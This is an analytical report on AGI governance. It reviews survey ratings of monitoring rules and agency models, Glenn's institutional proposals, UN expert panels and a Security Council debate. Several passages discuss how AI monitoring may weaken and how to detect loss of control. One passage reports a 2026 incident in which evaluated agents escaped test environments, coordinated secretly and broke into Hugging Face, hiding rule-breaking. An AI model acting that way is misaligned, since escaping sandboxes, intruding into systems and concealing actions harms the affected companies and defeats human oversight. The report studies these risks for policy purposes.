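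### Why prohibitions scored higher than monitoring

One participant rated the set of questions that included most of the honesty rules higher because they were very clear and applied strictly to the AGI. This participant found building limits into the system more realistic and more reassuring for users. Prohibitions also appear to place little burden on people, whereas inspections require companies to open their systems, users to keep records, and governments to pay for staff and trust one another.

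Two of the items would put audit software inside the AGI. The one that pauses the system got 55%, while the one connected to government systems got 29%, so respondents weren't against monitoring in general. The pausing software's clearer benefit may explain part of the difference, but respondents also seem to have cared about who would receive the information.

The most popular prohibitions are hard to enforce without some of the unpopular checks. Without a log or an earlier copy, an investigator can't easily show that an AGI altered a record, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is manipulating its users unless they have access to its conversations. A government that adopted only the highest-rated rules would have few ways to find out whether an AGI was breaking them.

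Companies already monitor their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out isolated test environments, monitoring and blocking safeguards that run from training to public release. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra computing needed for new monitoring that the company introduced in August. Survey respondents had no such figures to consider. Requiring this much monitoring from every company would impose a large expense, and a company that avoided it would have an advantage over its competitors.

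Monitoring may become less effective as AI systems change. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a study it published in May 2026, based partly on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and other organisations. Existing methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that future systems may lack. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in text that people can read. The study identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and the experts disagreed about whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

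AISI has since tracked these features in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. A law that prescribed one method of continuous audit could therefore quickly become outdated. This supports the more general requirement that governance be agile enough to adapt to changes in AGI (56%).

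### Early warning of superintelligence

Monitoring for signs of superintelligence scored 59%, well above any of the inspections. The UN agency would look for leading indicators and suggest actions to governments. One participant thought superintelligence might emerge by stealth and evade detection. Another replied that this was the reason to look for indicators beforehand. That reply is sound if the indicators appear before the system can hide them, but nobody yet knows whether they would.

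The 59% support does not necessarily reflect confidence that such a system would work. One participant who gave the item a 10 explained that they did so mostly to make informed discussions about the system more likely.

Specialists in intelligence, cyber security and AI have examined the closely related problem of how to detect an AI that has escaped human control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) found that most safety work tests models in laboratories before release, which leaves a significant gap once they are in use. Public information can help fill this gap but can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Cloud companies and other suppliers can see more of the relevant traces, but they aren't the ones now monitoring AI for safety risks.

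Verma (2026) also argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has fallen behind what AI can do, and that people can't control what they can't see. *Signals in the Noise* proposes a dedicated international monitoring capability, with the work split among several organisations and structured arrangements for sharing data. Companies and governments would have to give these organisations much of the access that respondents were reluctant to grant inspectors.

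## Which international body should oversee AGI?

The inspections, warnings and certificates in the survey's design need an organisation to run them. The Millennium Project points out that AGI, unlike nuclear energy and civil aviation, has no agreed international framework. In his 2023 paper for the European Commission, Glenn listed seven ways to create one and gave an objection to each.

### Glenn's seven models

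| Model | How it would govern | Glenn's objection |
|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Enforcement powers | Easiest to understand, but probably too static for AGI |
| A scientific panel like the IPCC | Works alongside international treaties | Has not led to a governance system for climate change |
| An international science and technology organisation | An online system shares information about AGIs | Would help people choose and use an AGI, but may not control how AGI evolves |
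| Global coordinating committees | National sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Flexible, but developers could avoid the standards in too many ways |
| Standards from the UN or from engineering and standards bodies | Auditors and licensing authorities apply them | Every country would have to ratify an agreement |
| Several existing bodies | Each takes one part of the work | Likely to happen to some extent, but would not cover every AGI |
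| A decentralised, semi-autonomous "TransInstitution" | Different kinds of organisation govern together | Perhaps the most effective, but the hardest to set up because the concepts are new |

The objections reflect three demands that Glenn makes of any system for governing AGI. It must keep up with AGI and even anticipate its changes, be enforceable worldwide, and exist before AGI does. He concedes that each demand seems unfeasible and all three together seem impossible, but adds that people once thought the same about sailing around the world and landing on the Moon. Those projects, however, didn't need rival governments to agree on rules.

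The demands also conflict. A treaty with inspectors and penalties might bind every country, but its members would have to renegotiate it when the technology changed. Coordinating committees could react faster, but a developer who disliked one country's court rulings could move to another.

Glenn thought the TransInstitution could be the most effective of the seven, but he has publicly campaigned for a more conventional body. Later that year, in the press release for the Phase 1 report, The Millennium Project quoted him calling for a UN convention on AGI and a UN AGI agency to enforce it. The panel he chaired for the former Assembly presidents also proposed studying such an agency.

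### Five models for the survey

Participants in the Real-Time Delphi rated how effective each of five models would be, on a scale from "very high" to "very low" with "50/50" in the middle. Two of the models were adapted from Glenn's list. One added a set of narrow AIs to assist the TransInstitution, and the other added a new UN agency to lead the existing bodies. No question covered an agency modelled on the IAEA, although Glenn had called that the easiest model to understand.

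Under the model of **a mixed body with narrow AIs**, governments, companies, academics and civil society would run the body together. Each narrow AI would handle one task, such as checking an AGI's logs, and report continuously to the people in charge and to national AGI agencies. Anyone whose system met the requirements could build an AGI. Of the 179 people who rated this model, 90 expected its effectiveness to be high or very high.

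One supporter thought something like it would eventually become the real governance model, once UN and national leaders had learned enough to create it. Another participant liked using narrow AI but wondered which humans could follow millions of AGI developments and uses, comparing the job to one person handling all the world's air traffic control.

Narrow AIs might also be too limited to supervise AGI. One participant thought they could calculate well-defined indicators but couldn't judge whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle. In an optimistic scenario in his 2023 paper, Glenn imagined a UN agency using an AGI to help govern the others, because nothing else could keep up with them. An AGI might supervise better than a collection of narrow systems, but somebody would then have to supervise it too.

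In one model, a new UN AGI agency would take the lead, while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the WTO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) managed some functions. The survey didn't list those functions, but the ITU might handle technical standards, the WTO trade in AGI services, and the UNDP access for poorer countries. Companies could build AGI under national licences, but governments would control the institutions overseeing them. Of 184 respondents, 85 rated this model high or very high.

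The best argument for a UN-led system is legitimacy. One participant expected countries to trust it more than a mixed body or any other model. The main complaint was about speed. One participant called all existing institutions "dangerously slow", and another saw too many agendas. A more constructive suggestion was to set rules for what happens when the bodies disagree, including time limits for decisions. Without such rules, the trade body and the AGI agency could give a developer different answers, and nobody could settle the matter.

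**Decentralised AGI.** AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers and organisations. Anyone could contribute, and no single body would own it. The example in the question was SingularityNET, the platform that Ben Goertzel runs. It was not a neutral example, because the project's team included a senior editor from Mindplex, which is part of SingularityNET. Of the 187 respondents, 84 rated this model high or very high.

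A supporter argued that open development of large models was probably the only way to ensure that AI evolved in plain sight, so that people could quickly develop defences against harmful uses. An opponent replied, in effect, that "no ownership means no accountability". If an unowned AGI caused a disaster, a court would have no obvious defendant and a regulator no licence to revoke.

Another participant predicted a class system among AGIs, with many open and trustworthy ones that individually had no power and numerous others that had enormous power because governments or companies backed them. This is a serious problem for anyone who favours decentralisation to prevent concentrations of power, because nothing in the decentralised model stops a rich company from running the shared code on far more computers than everyone else.

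**Pooled chips.** A treaty would put the most powerful chips for training and running AI models into a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres. Every country in the treaty would have "symmetric access rights". Companies and researchers would then need time at one of these centres to build an AGI, unless they could do it with weaker chips. Of the five models, only this one would control who builds AGI by controlling the equipment. Of 180 respondents, 75 rated it high or very high.

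In a later answer, a participant argued for controlling equipment by comparing it with restrictions on uranium enrichment. Inspectors would also have far fewer sites to watch. But someone would have to define "symmetric". If Iceland and India got equal computing time, India would have much less per person, while allocating it by population would give Iceland almost nothing.

One participant objected that companies would lose the profits that pay for AGI research, governments would refuse to surrender what they had built to beat their rivals, and the centres would be a tempting target for hackers. Another thought it was too late to define the most powerful chips and preferred to track chip sales and energy use. Governments could probably agree on tracking sooner because it would leave the chips with their owners, but it would only show where someone might be building an AGI.

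**Separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI.** A UN AI agency would have one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI. This governance model does not specify who could build an AGI, so that would depend on the agency's rules. Of 190 respondents, 78 rated it high or very high.

One participant supported separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI because narrow AIs are tools, whereas an AGI would be more like a person whom humans should consult. Others expected the two divisions to argue over borderline systems. They would immediately argue over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president calls AGI, because the survey's wording classifies frontier models as narrow AI. One participant suggested a single division with experts on both, so that the agency could reclassify a system without transferring its case to another division.

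### Did the experts really prefer one model?

The table gives the results from The Millennium Project's counts. In the mean, an answer of "very high" counts as 5 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed body with narrow AIs | 90 of 179 (50.3%) | 30.2% | 19.6% | 3.43 |
| UN agency sharing functions | 85 of 184 (46.2%) | 29.3% | 24.5% | 3.29 |
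| Decentralised AGI | 84 of 187 (44.9%) | 30.5% | 24.6% | 3.26 |
| Pooled chips | 75 of 180 (41.7%) | 22.8% | 35.6% | 3.07 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 78 of 190 (41.1%) | 33.2% | 25.8% | 3.16 |

The project reported 51% support for the mixed body because it added two rounded figures, 17% and 34%, but the exact share is 50.3%. If one of the 90 supporters had answered "50/50" instead, the mixed body would have fallen just short of a majority.

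The mixed body leads the agency with two divisions by 9.2 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, suppose that two separate random groups had rated the two models. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one pair of groups to another, is then:

√(0.503 × 0.497 ÷ 179 + 0.411 × 0.589 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

To be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, the gap between the highest and lowest shares would have to be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 10.1 points. It is smaller than that, so this test doesn't distinguish the highest share from the lowest, or the models in between from each other.

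In the means, which use all five answers, pooled chips drop to last place and the agency with two divisions moves up to fourth. The mixed body leads pooled chips by 0.36 points (about 2.9 standard errors) and the agency with two divisions by 0.27 points (about 2.3). Both leads pass the 5% test, but five models make ten pairs, and with ten comparisons a gap of 2.3 standard errors could fairly easily appear by chance. Averaging also treats the step from "low" to "50/50" as equal to the step from "high" to "very high".

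The clearest difference is in the low ratings, where about 36% of respondents expected pooled chips to be ineffective, compared with 20% for the mixed body, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. Pooled chips also received the fewest "50/50" answers. The survey is better evidence of doubts about pooling chips than of enthusiasm for any alternative.

These tests treat the people who rated each model as separate groups, but the groups overlapped heavily. Only 229 people answered any of the survey's questions, so at least 140 must have rated both the mixed body and the agency with two divisions. How much someone trusts international institutions might raise or lower all their ratings. A paired test, which compares each person's ratings with one another, would remove this effect and could probably detect smaller differences, but it requires individual answers, and the project published only totals.

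The Millennium Project recruited the participants through its local groups and other contacts, not by random sampling, so even a statistically significant difference wouldn't show what AGI experts in general think.

Another problem with the question about decentralised AGI is that some of the 84 high ratings may have come from people who thought the model was inevitable, rather than from people who thought it would work well. Several participants commented that decentralised development would probably happen anyway.

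The five models could be combined. For example, one UN agency could have two divisions, share work with the ITU and supervise pooled chips. The shares of participants who rated each model highly add up to about 224%, so participants on average expected roughly two of the five to be effective. A government choosing between the models would learn more from a question that made people pick one.

### The nuclear comparison

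Experts in the Phase 1 report often cited the IAEA, but they proposed different roles for a body like it. Stuart Russell thought that "something like the IAEA would be a start", with regulation eventually extending to computer hardware. Gary Marcus wanted a well-funded organisation that would do research and build tools against cybercrime and disinformation. Yudong Yang wanted the UN General Assembly to authorise a similar body to regulate the use of AGI in weapons.

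Lambert Hogenhout, a senior data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, thought an international agency for AI could do some good but would be much harder to set up than the IAEA was.

One reason, also raised at the Finnish workshop, is that the IAEA dealt with bombs that already existed, while nobody knew what AI could do in five or ten years. But Glenn demands a system that exists before AGI, and waiting for a proven danger would defeat that purpose.

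Hogenhout also pointed out that nuclear technology needs rare materials and specialised equipment, whereas researchers share AI methods openly and many people can get the hardware. Someone could therefore develop AI more or less unnoticed. His argument is strongest if people can build AGI on modest equipment. If AGI takes a huge data centre, inspectors could look for the building and its electricity supply, but they would still have to find out what the computers inside were doing.

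AI also lacks a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel normally needs much less enrichment than a bomb. AI has no equivalent measurement, and Hogenhout expected its many grey areas to make international agreement on ethics difficult. He thought an agency could at least start with the ethical principles that UN member states agreed on in 2021.

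Hogenhout's last and strongest argument against the comparison with the IAEA was that military use is not the only risk from AI, or even the main one. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. But an AGI might escape human control while doing the peaceful work its owner had declared. An inspector who confirmed that a hospital was using its AGI only for medicine would still not know whether the hospital could keep it under control.

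Irakli Beridze, the UN crime institute's AI specialist, wanted negotiators to study how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with verification, but said they couldn't copy any of the treaties directly. Because AGI keeps changing, unlike what the IAEA oversees, he thought it might need a new kind of international organisation.

*Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (Antonelli, 2026) reports that about 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for an international safety body that would inspect AI systems and isolate models from the internet. According to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely that same month. He thought verification was practically impossible because developers may keep their most advanced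 work secret, and because AI spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be part of many other systems.

Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which would be the hardest agreement to verify because a single hidden project could break it. An agreement covering only the largest computing centres would be easier to verify, but it would miss anyone who built AGI without one.

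In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Several of the survey's models could fit that description. A UN agency run by governments would find it harder to claim independence than a body of outside experts, but would be more likely to get governments to cooperate.

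### The aviation alternative

One model that participants in the Real-Time Delphi suggested themselves was civil aviation, in which countries issue licences and the UN coordinates. The survey's two-level design for AGI licensing is closer to this model than to the IAEA's, because national authorities would do most of the work.

Aviation gives countries a strong reason to meet common standards. Under the international aviation treaty, a country can refuse to recognise another's certificates if they fall below the agreed minimum, so careless inspectors can keep their own country's airlines from flying abroad. Something similar might work for AGI if hospitals, banks and governments in the larger markets bought only from developers with a recognised licence.

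But unlike an aircraft, an AGI doesn't have to land in a country to be used there. People could reach it over the internet even if their country had refused to license it, and it could harm countries where it had no customers. Aviation regulators have also learned a great deal from crashes, whereas the retired OECD official in Phase 1 doubted that anyone could recover from a single failure with superintelligence. The official still named civil aviation among the best starting points for governing AI.

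The aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, just as the survey's design covers only nonmilitary AGI. The exclusion is less of a problem for aviation, because passengers can fly safely even if air forces follow different rules, as long as military aircraft keep out of the way. But if a military AGI escaped human control, safe civilian AGIs might offer little protection.

The aviation and nuclear comparisons suit different parts of the problem. Airlines and their governments mostly share the goal of preventing crashes, so coordination and mutual recognition accomplish a lot. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for governments that want to cheat. A company selling an AGI to hospitals looks more like an airline, while a government racing to build one before its rivals looks more like a country with a secret enrichment plant. An agency for AGI would probably have to deal with both.

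### What powers should the agency have?

Participants also rated possible features of a UN AGI agency. These percentages are top-rating shares, unlike the effectiveness ratings for the five models.

| Feature of the agency | Top-rating share |
|---|---|
| Can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| Includes AGI experts and ethicists from the public and private sectors in its management | 60% |
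| Can govern both centralised and decentralised AGI systems | 47% |
| Develops protocols for interactions between AGIs from different countries and companies | 39% |
| Can regulate or intercept chip deliveries and electricity use for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Puts its own governance software in every AGI | 33% |
| Learns from how weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% |

Deterring arms races, the most popular item, is an aim, and the agency would need some means of achieving it. The most forceful means on the list is control over chips and electricity, but its share of top ratings is 28 percentage points lower. If the same people rated both items, at least 28% of them gave a top rating to deterring arms races but not to controlling chips and electricity. They may have preferred diplomacy or economic incentives, which other participants recommended. They may also have doubted that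 a UN agency could ever have such powers.

Learning from weapons treaties got the lowest rating of the seven, even though it would commit the agency to very little. The wording may have lowered the rating, because the survey named the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties only as "NPT, CWC, and BWC", abbreviations that many participants from outside arms control may not have recognised. The biological weapons treaty also has no formal verification system, so an agency could mainly learn from it what happens without one.

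Some participants had a more basic objection. One argued that international controls had failed to stop land mines, nuclear proliferation and drugs, all of which inspectors can physically examine, and that AGI would be much harder to control. This is a reason to expect violations, but a less convincing reason to ignore the earlier treaties, because an agency that knew how countries had deceived inspectors would be better prepared for the next attempt.

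The protocols for interactions between AGIs (39%) address a problem that a licence for a single system wouldn't cover. Two AGIs might each pass their safety tests and still cause harm together, for example if competing banks' systems kept reacting to each other's trades. One participant thought such protocols made a lot of sense but would be difficult to put into law. The agency might therefore have to start with technical standards and add legal duties only after it had seen how these systems behave.

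Participants' own proposals differed on how much authority the agency should have. One would let it step in only where citizens, civil society and states couldn't regulate themselves. Another participant thought the UN was good at building consensus and setting standards but not equipped to monitor or enforce AGI rules worldwide. This participant suggested an international review court that could impose sanctions or seek compensation. A third proposed an audit system run by countries not directly involved in AI, which would reduce conflicts of interest but might leave the auditors without enough expertise.

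Another participant wanted majority voting in the agency, a time limit on every rule, and no veto for any country. Time limits would help the system keep up with AGI, as Glenn demanded, because members would have to review old rules regularly. The ban on vetoes would be much harder to negotiate. The United States and China would have little reason to join an agency in which countries without advanced AI could outvote them. But if each had a veto, either could block action against its own developers.

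## What have UN expert panels recommended, and have governments acted?

Only governments could set up such an agency, and since 2024 three expert panels linked to the UN have advised them on AI. Only one panel, which Jerome Glenn chaired for the council of former General Assembly presidents, was specifically about AGI. It asked governments to do more than the other two did, though it had the least official standing.

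| | Advisory Body | Council of Presidents panel | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The Secretary-General, October 2023 | Former Assembly presidents, after a 2024 declaration | The General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Task | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | Alert the Assembly to AGI and propose a response | Assess the evidence on AI |
| Selection | From more than 2,000 nominations | Glenn formed the group | The Secretary-General recommended members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them |
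| Members | 39 | 9 | 40 |
| Main output | Final report, September 2024 | Report, May 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026; brief on loss of control, September 2026 |

### The Advisory Body and the question of an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI to cover all kinds of AI. Its members served in a personal capacity, as Glenn's panel later did. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents "a majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. This let a large, varied group publish a single text, but readers can't tell how many members supported each proposal.

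The Advisory Body's proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency, but said governments might have to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Glenn wants an agency in place before AGI exists, so by his reasoning, waiting for the risks to grow could mean acting too late.

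The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was also trying to include more countries in AI governance. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives, while only seven, all developed, took part in every one. The Advisory Body therefore wanted a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", spread across several institutions. Countries that have never taken part in these talks may well care more about joining them than about licence conditions for systems they have no prospect of building.

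### The former presidents' panel

Glenn's panel originated in the Seoul Declaration of 2024, in which the former Assembly presidents asked for expert guidance on AGI. (Governments had adopted a different Seoul Declaration at an AI summit that May.) The panel's terms of reference are in the annex to UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*, the Dutch edition of its report. They provided for five to eight members, who were to meet online from January 2025 and finish a first report in time for the presidents' meeting in Bratislava that April.

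The panel had nine members. Besides Glenn, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Mariana Todorova, they included Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Jaan Tallinn, who had also sat on the Advisory Body. Joon Ho Kwak advised South Korea's AI safety institute. Renan Araujo and José Jaime Villalobos worked on international AI governance at research and advocacy organisations. All nine thought AGI might well arrive within the decade.

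They asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, which would consider four proposals:

- a global observatory to track AGI research and give governments early warnings
- an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether a UN AGI agency is feasible

The panel's request for a special session largely followed its terms of reference, which already described such a session as probably the quickest and most cost-effective way to start a global conversation. They also required the panel to stress the urgency of AGI and help mobilise the Assembly. A panel free to choose might have made the same request, or it might have preferred to put AGI on the agenda of the UN dialogue on AI that governments were already planning.

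The observatory resembles the monitoring for superintelligence in the Real-Time Delphi. It would draw on the work of the UN Scientific Panel and on a UNESCO method for assessing countries' readiness for AI. But the proposal includes no right to enter laboratories or examine unreleased models. If the observatory relied on what companies chose to publish, its warnings would probably come late.

In the survey, certification meant that a UN agency would approve a country's licensing procedure. Glenn's May 2026 slides instead describe certifying the security, development and use of AGI, and verifying that it is aligned with human values and doesn't deceive people. The certifier would therefore have to judge the systems themselves, which several survey participants thought was impossible.

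A framework convention is a treaty that sets out common aims and leaves most detailed obligations to later protocols. UNCPGA's panel wanted this one to set red lines for development and define levels of risk, each with a proportionate international response. The responses would range from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI. The panel did not mention licensing anywhere else, and it did not say what a developer would have to prove.

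Governments can usually agree on a framework sooner than on a complete treaty, but binding commitments may take much longer. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding targets, in 1997. The protocol didn't take effect until 2005. A similar 13-year gap would be too long if AGI arrives within the decade.

The proposal for an agency is the most cautious of the four. Glenn had been calling for a UN AGI agency since 2023, but his panel asked only for a feasibility study, preferably a quick one, which people can support even if they disagree about creating an agency. The panel mentioned the IAEA as a possible model and added that AGI is much more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

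The document also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. The annex adds that it can edit its own code. By late 2026, a delegate might have concluded that AGI existed under the first definition but not under the second.

### Was it a UN warning?

The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the report on 28 May and said that the President of the General Assembly had formally received it. Some newspapers and broadcasters then overstated its authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* said that "the United Nations has warned" about AGI.

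The council that convened the panel consists of former presidents of the Assembly. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on his blog dw2, David Wood dates the council to 1992 and compares it to the British House of Lords, where he says retired politicians often show more wisdom than they did in office. But the council has less power than the Lords, which can amend and delay legislation. Former Assembly presidents have no vote in the Assembly and can't commit any government.

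A more accurate headline would have said that nine experts advised a group of retired diplomats and politicians, who passed the advice on. Member states did not write the report or vote on it. This doesn't weaken its arguments, and Bengio and Russell know far more about AI than most delegates do. But a reader who mistook it for an official UN position would have overestimated how close governments were to acting on it.

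### The Scientific Panel and loss of control

The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, so this panel has the official standing that Glenn's lacked. But its task is narrower, because its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel can tell governments that safeguards are failing, but not that they should require a licence.

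The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The assessment covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety, but AGI is not one of them. The panel also said that governments that wait for clear evidence before regulating AI may wait too long, which is close to Glenn's argument about lead time.

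Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, went somewhat further in the press release. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI is growing, and that science can't guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm.

Bengio had been less optimistic about his colleagues two months earlier. Glenn's slides for the former Assembly presidents reproduce a message from Bengio saying that there was "unfortunately no AGI working group" in the Scientific Panel. One group was looking at misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and related security problems, but most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power.

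Bengio wrote that members resisted anything more hypothetical. He expected them to mention deception by AI but not to name loss of control as a plausible consequence. The resistance came from members with industry ties and from "ordinary academics". This is the view of one co-chair who had taken a side, and the other members might describe the disagreement as a matter of evidence. In his slides, Glenn proposed asking for a working group on AGI, which suggests he did not expect the panel to take up the subject on its own.

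In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how the agents got out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, to the incident.

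In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio names three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that permits it. He says all three were present together in a real system. The panel found that stopping the agents involved did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

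The panel's first lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its second, which it considered more serious, was that current training methods can leave agents with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it treat the uncertainty as a reason to feel safe.

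The panel was at first reluctant to address the subject, according to Bengio, but within four months it had published a brief on it. The panel still hadn't taken up AGI. The brief is about existing agents, and members who distrusted forecasts could support it because they had an actual break-in to examine.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. It also criticises the panel's choice of incident and lack of transparency. The panel did acknowledge the security failures, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

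The emphasis still matters when designing a licence. A licensing authority should inspect companies' premises and make them pay for the damage if they were careless. But if the training produced agents that hide their actions, the authority would also need evidence about the model, because even a perfectly secure company could release a dangerous system. The survey's licence conditions included checks on both companies and models.

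### The special session that nobody called

The campaign for a special session began before Glenn's panel existed. On 9 September 2024, 230 political, business and academic leaders asked the incoming Assembly president, Philémon Yang, to convene one, according to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). They wanted the session to set up a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI, with separate sections on narrow AI and AGI. The convention might then lead to an agency.

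The letter's recipient couldn't grant the request alone. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193) asks for one. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States couldn't block a session that 97 others wanted. The campaign's main difficulty has been getting governments to ask for a session.

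*A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) evaluates an open letter issued through the Club of Rome that made the same request. In May 2026, a year after his panel reported, Glenn still listed a request by member states among the points for discussion. His list also included drafting a resolution to create a committee for the feasibility study, so that study had not started either. No special session on AGI appears to have been called by early December.

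### What governments set up instead

The August 2025 resolution that created the Scientific Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* explains that governments and others will meet once a year for up to two days, alongside UN conferences in Geneva or New York. The listed topics include safety, trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source development and the gap between rich and poor countries, but not AGI or licensing.

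The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, mentions thousands of participants, 1,600 written contributions and four groups of themes. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the final plenary as an opportunity "to reflect on key messages". The Dialogue is for discussing issues and sharing experience, so governments would need a separate process to negotiate a convention. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

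AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But heads of government who mention AI may be asking for different things, such as safety rules, cheaper computing or a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The Security Council hears a case for licensing

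On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI was spreading expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the matter within the Council's responsibilities. The same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

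Bengio made the most direct case for licensing. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said governments should license frontier AI (the most advanced models) as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". The survey's conditions, by contrast, left it unclear whether a developer needed permission before training. Bengio was giving his own opinion, not a finding of the Scientific Panel's 40 members, because the panel doesn't prescribe policy.

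The three company leaders who spoke wanted international rules, but the proposals in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) don't include a licence:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast reporting of incidents. He said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
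- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests and a way for countries to verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents had done. He warned against frightening stories about AI and wanted more open-source tools, so that a few companies or countries don't hold all the power.

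Delangue's records resemble the survey's flight-recorder logs, which raised concerns about users' privacy. Records of a company's agents during testing would contain far less information about the public, but they might expose trade secrets.

The Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto its decisions, took very different positions. The table draws on ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and on Xinhua's Chinese-language reports on China's statement and the wider debate.

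| Country | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Worries about control don't justify a pause or new global governance structures |
| China | The UN should be the main channel for a widely supported global framework, and every country should be free to choose its AI |
| Russia | Each country should decide its own controls, and governments should hold talks by consensus |
| France | Countries should write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism |
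| United Kingdom | The world needs a single set of safety standards, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027 |

*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the same White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said at a Council meeting a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" international efforts to control AI centrally. In 2026 he said that even dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". While that remains the policy, the United States is unlikely to accept a UN agency that certifies its licensing procedures, and most of the leading developers are American.

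China sounds much closer to Glenn's proposals, but it did not ask for an AGI agency or inspections. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, and invited other countries to join. He also objected to exclusive technology blocs that make countries take sides. China may want the UN to set general principles while an organisation where China has more influence does the practical work, or it may simply see the two as complementary.

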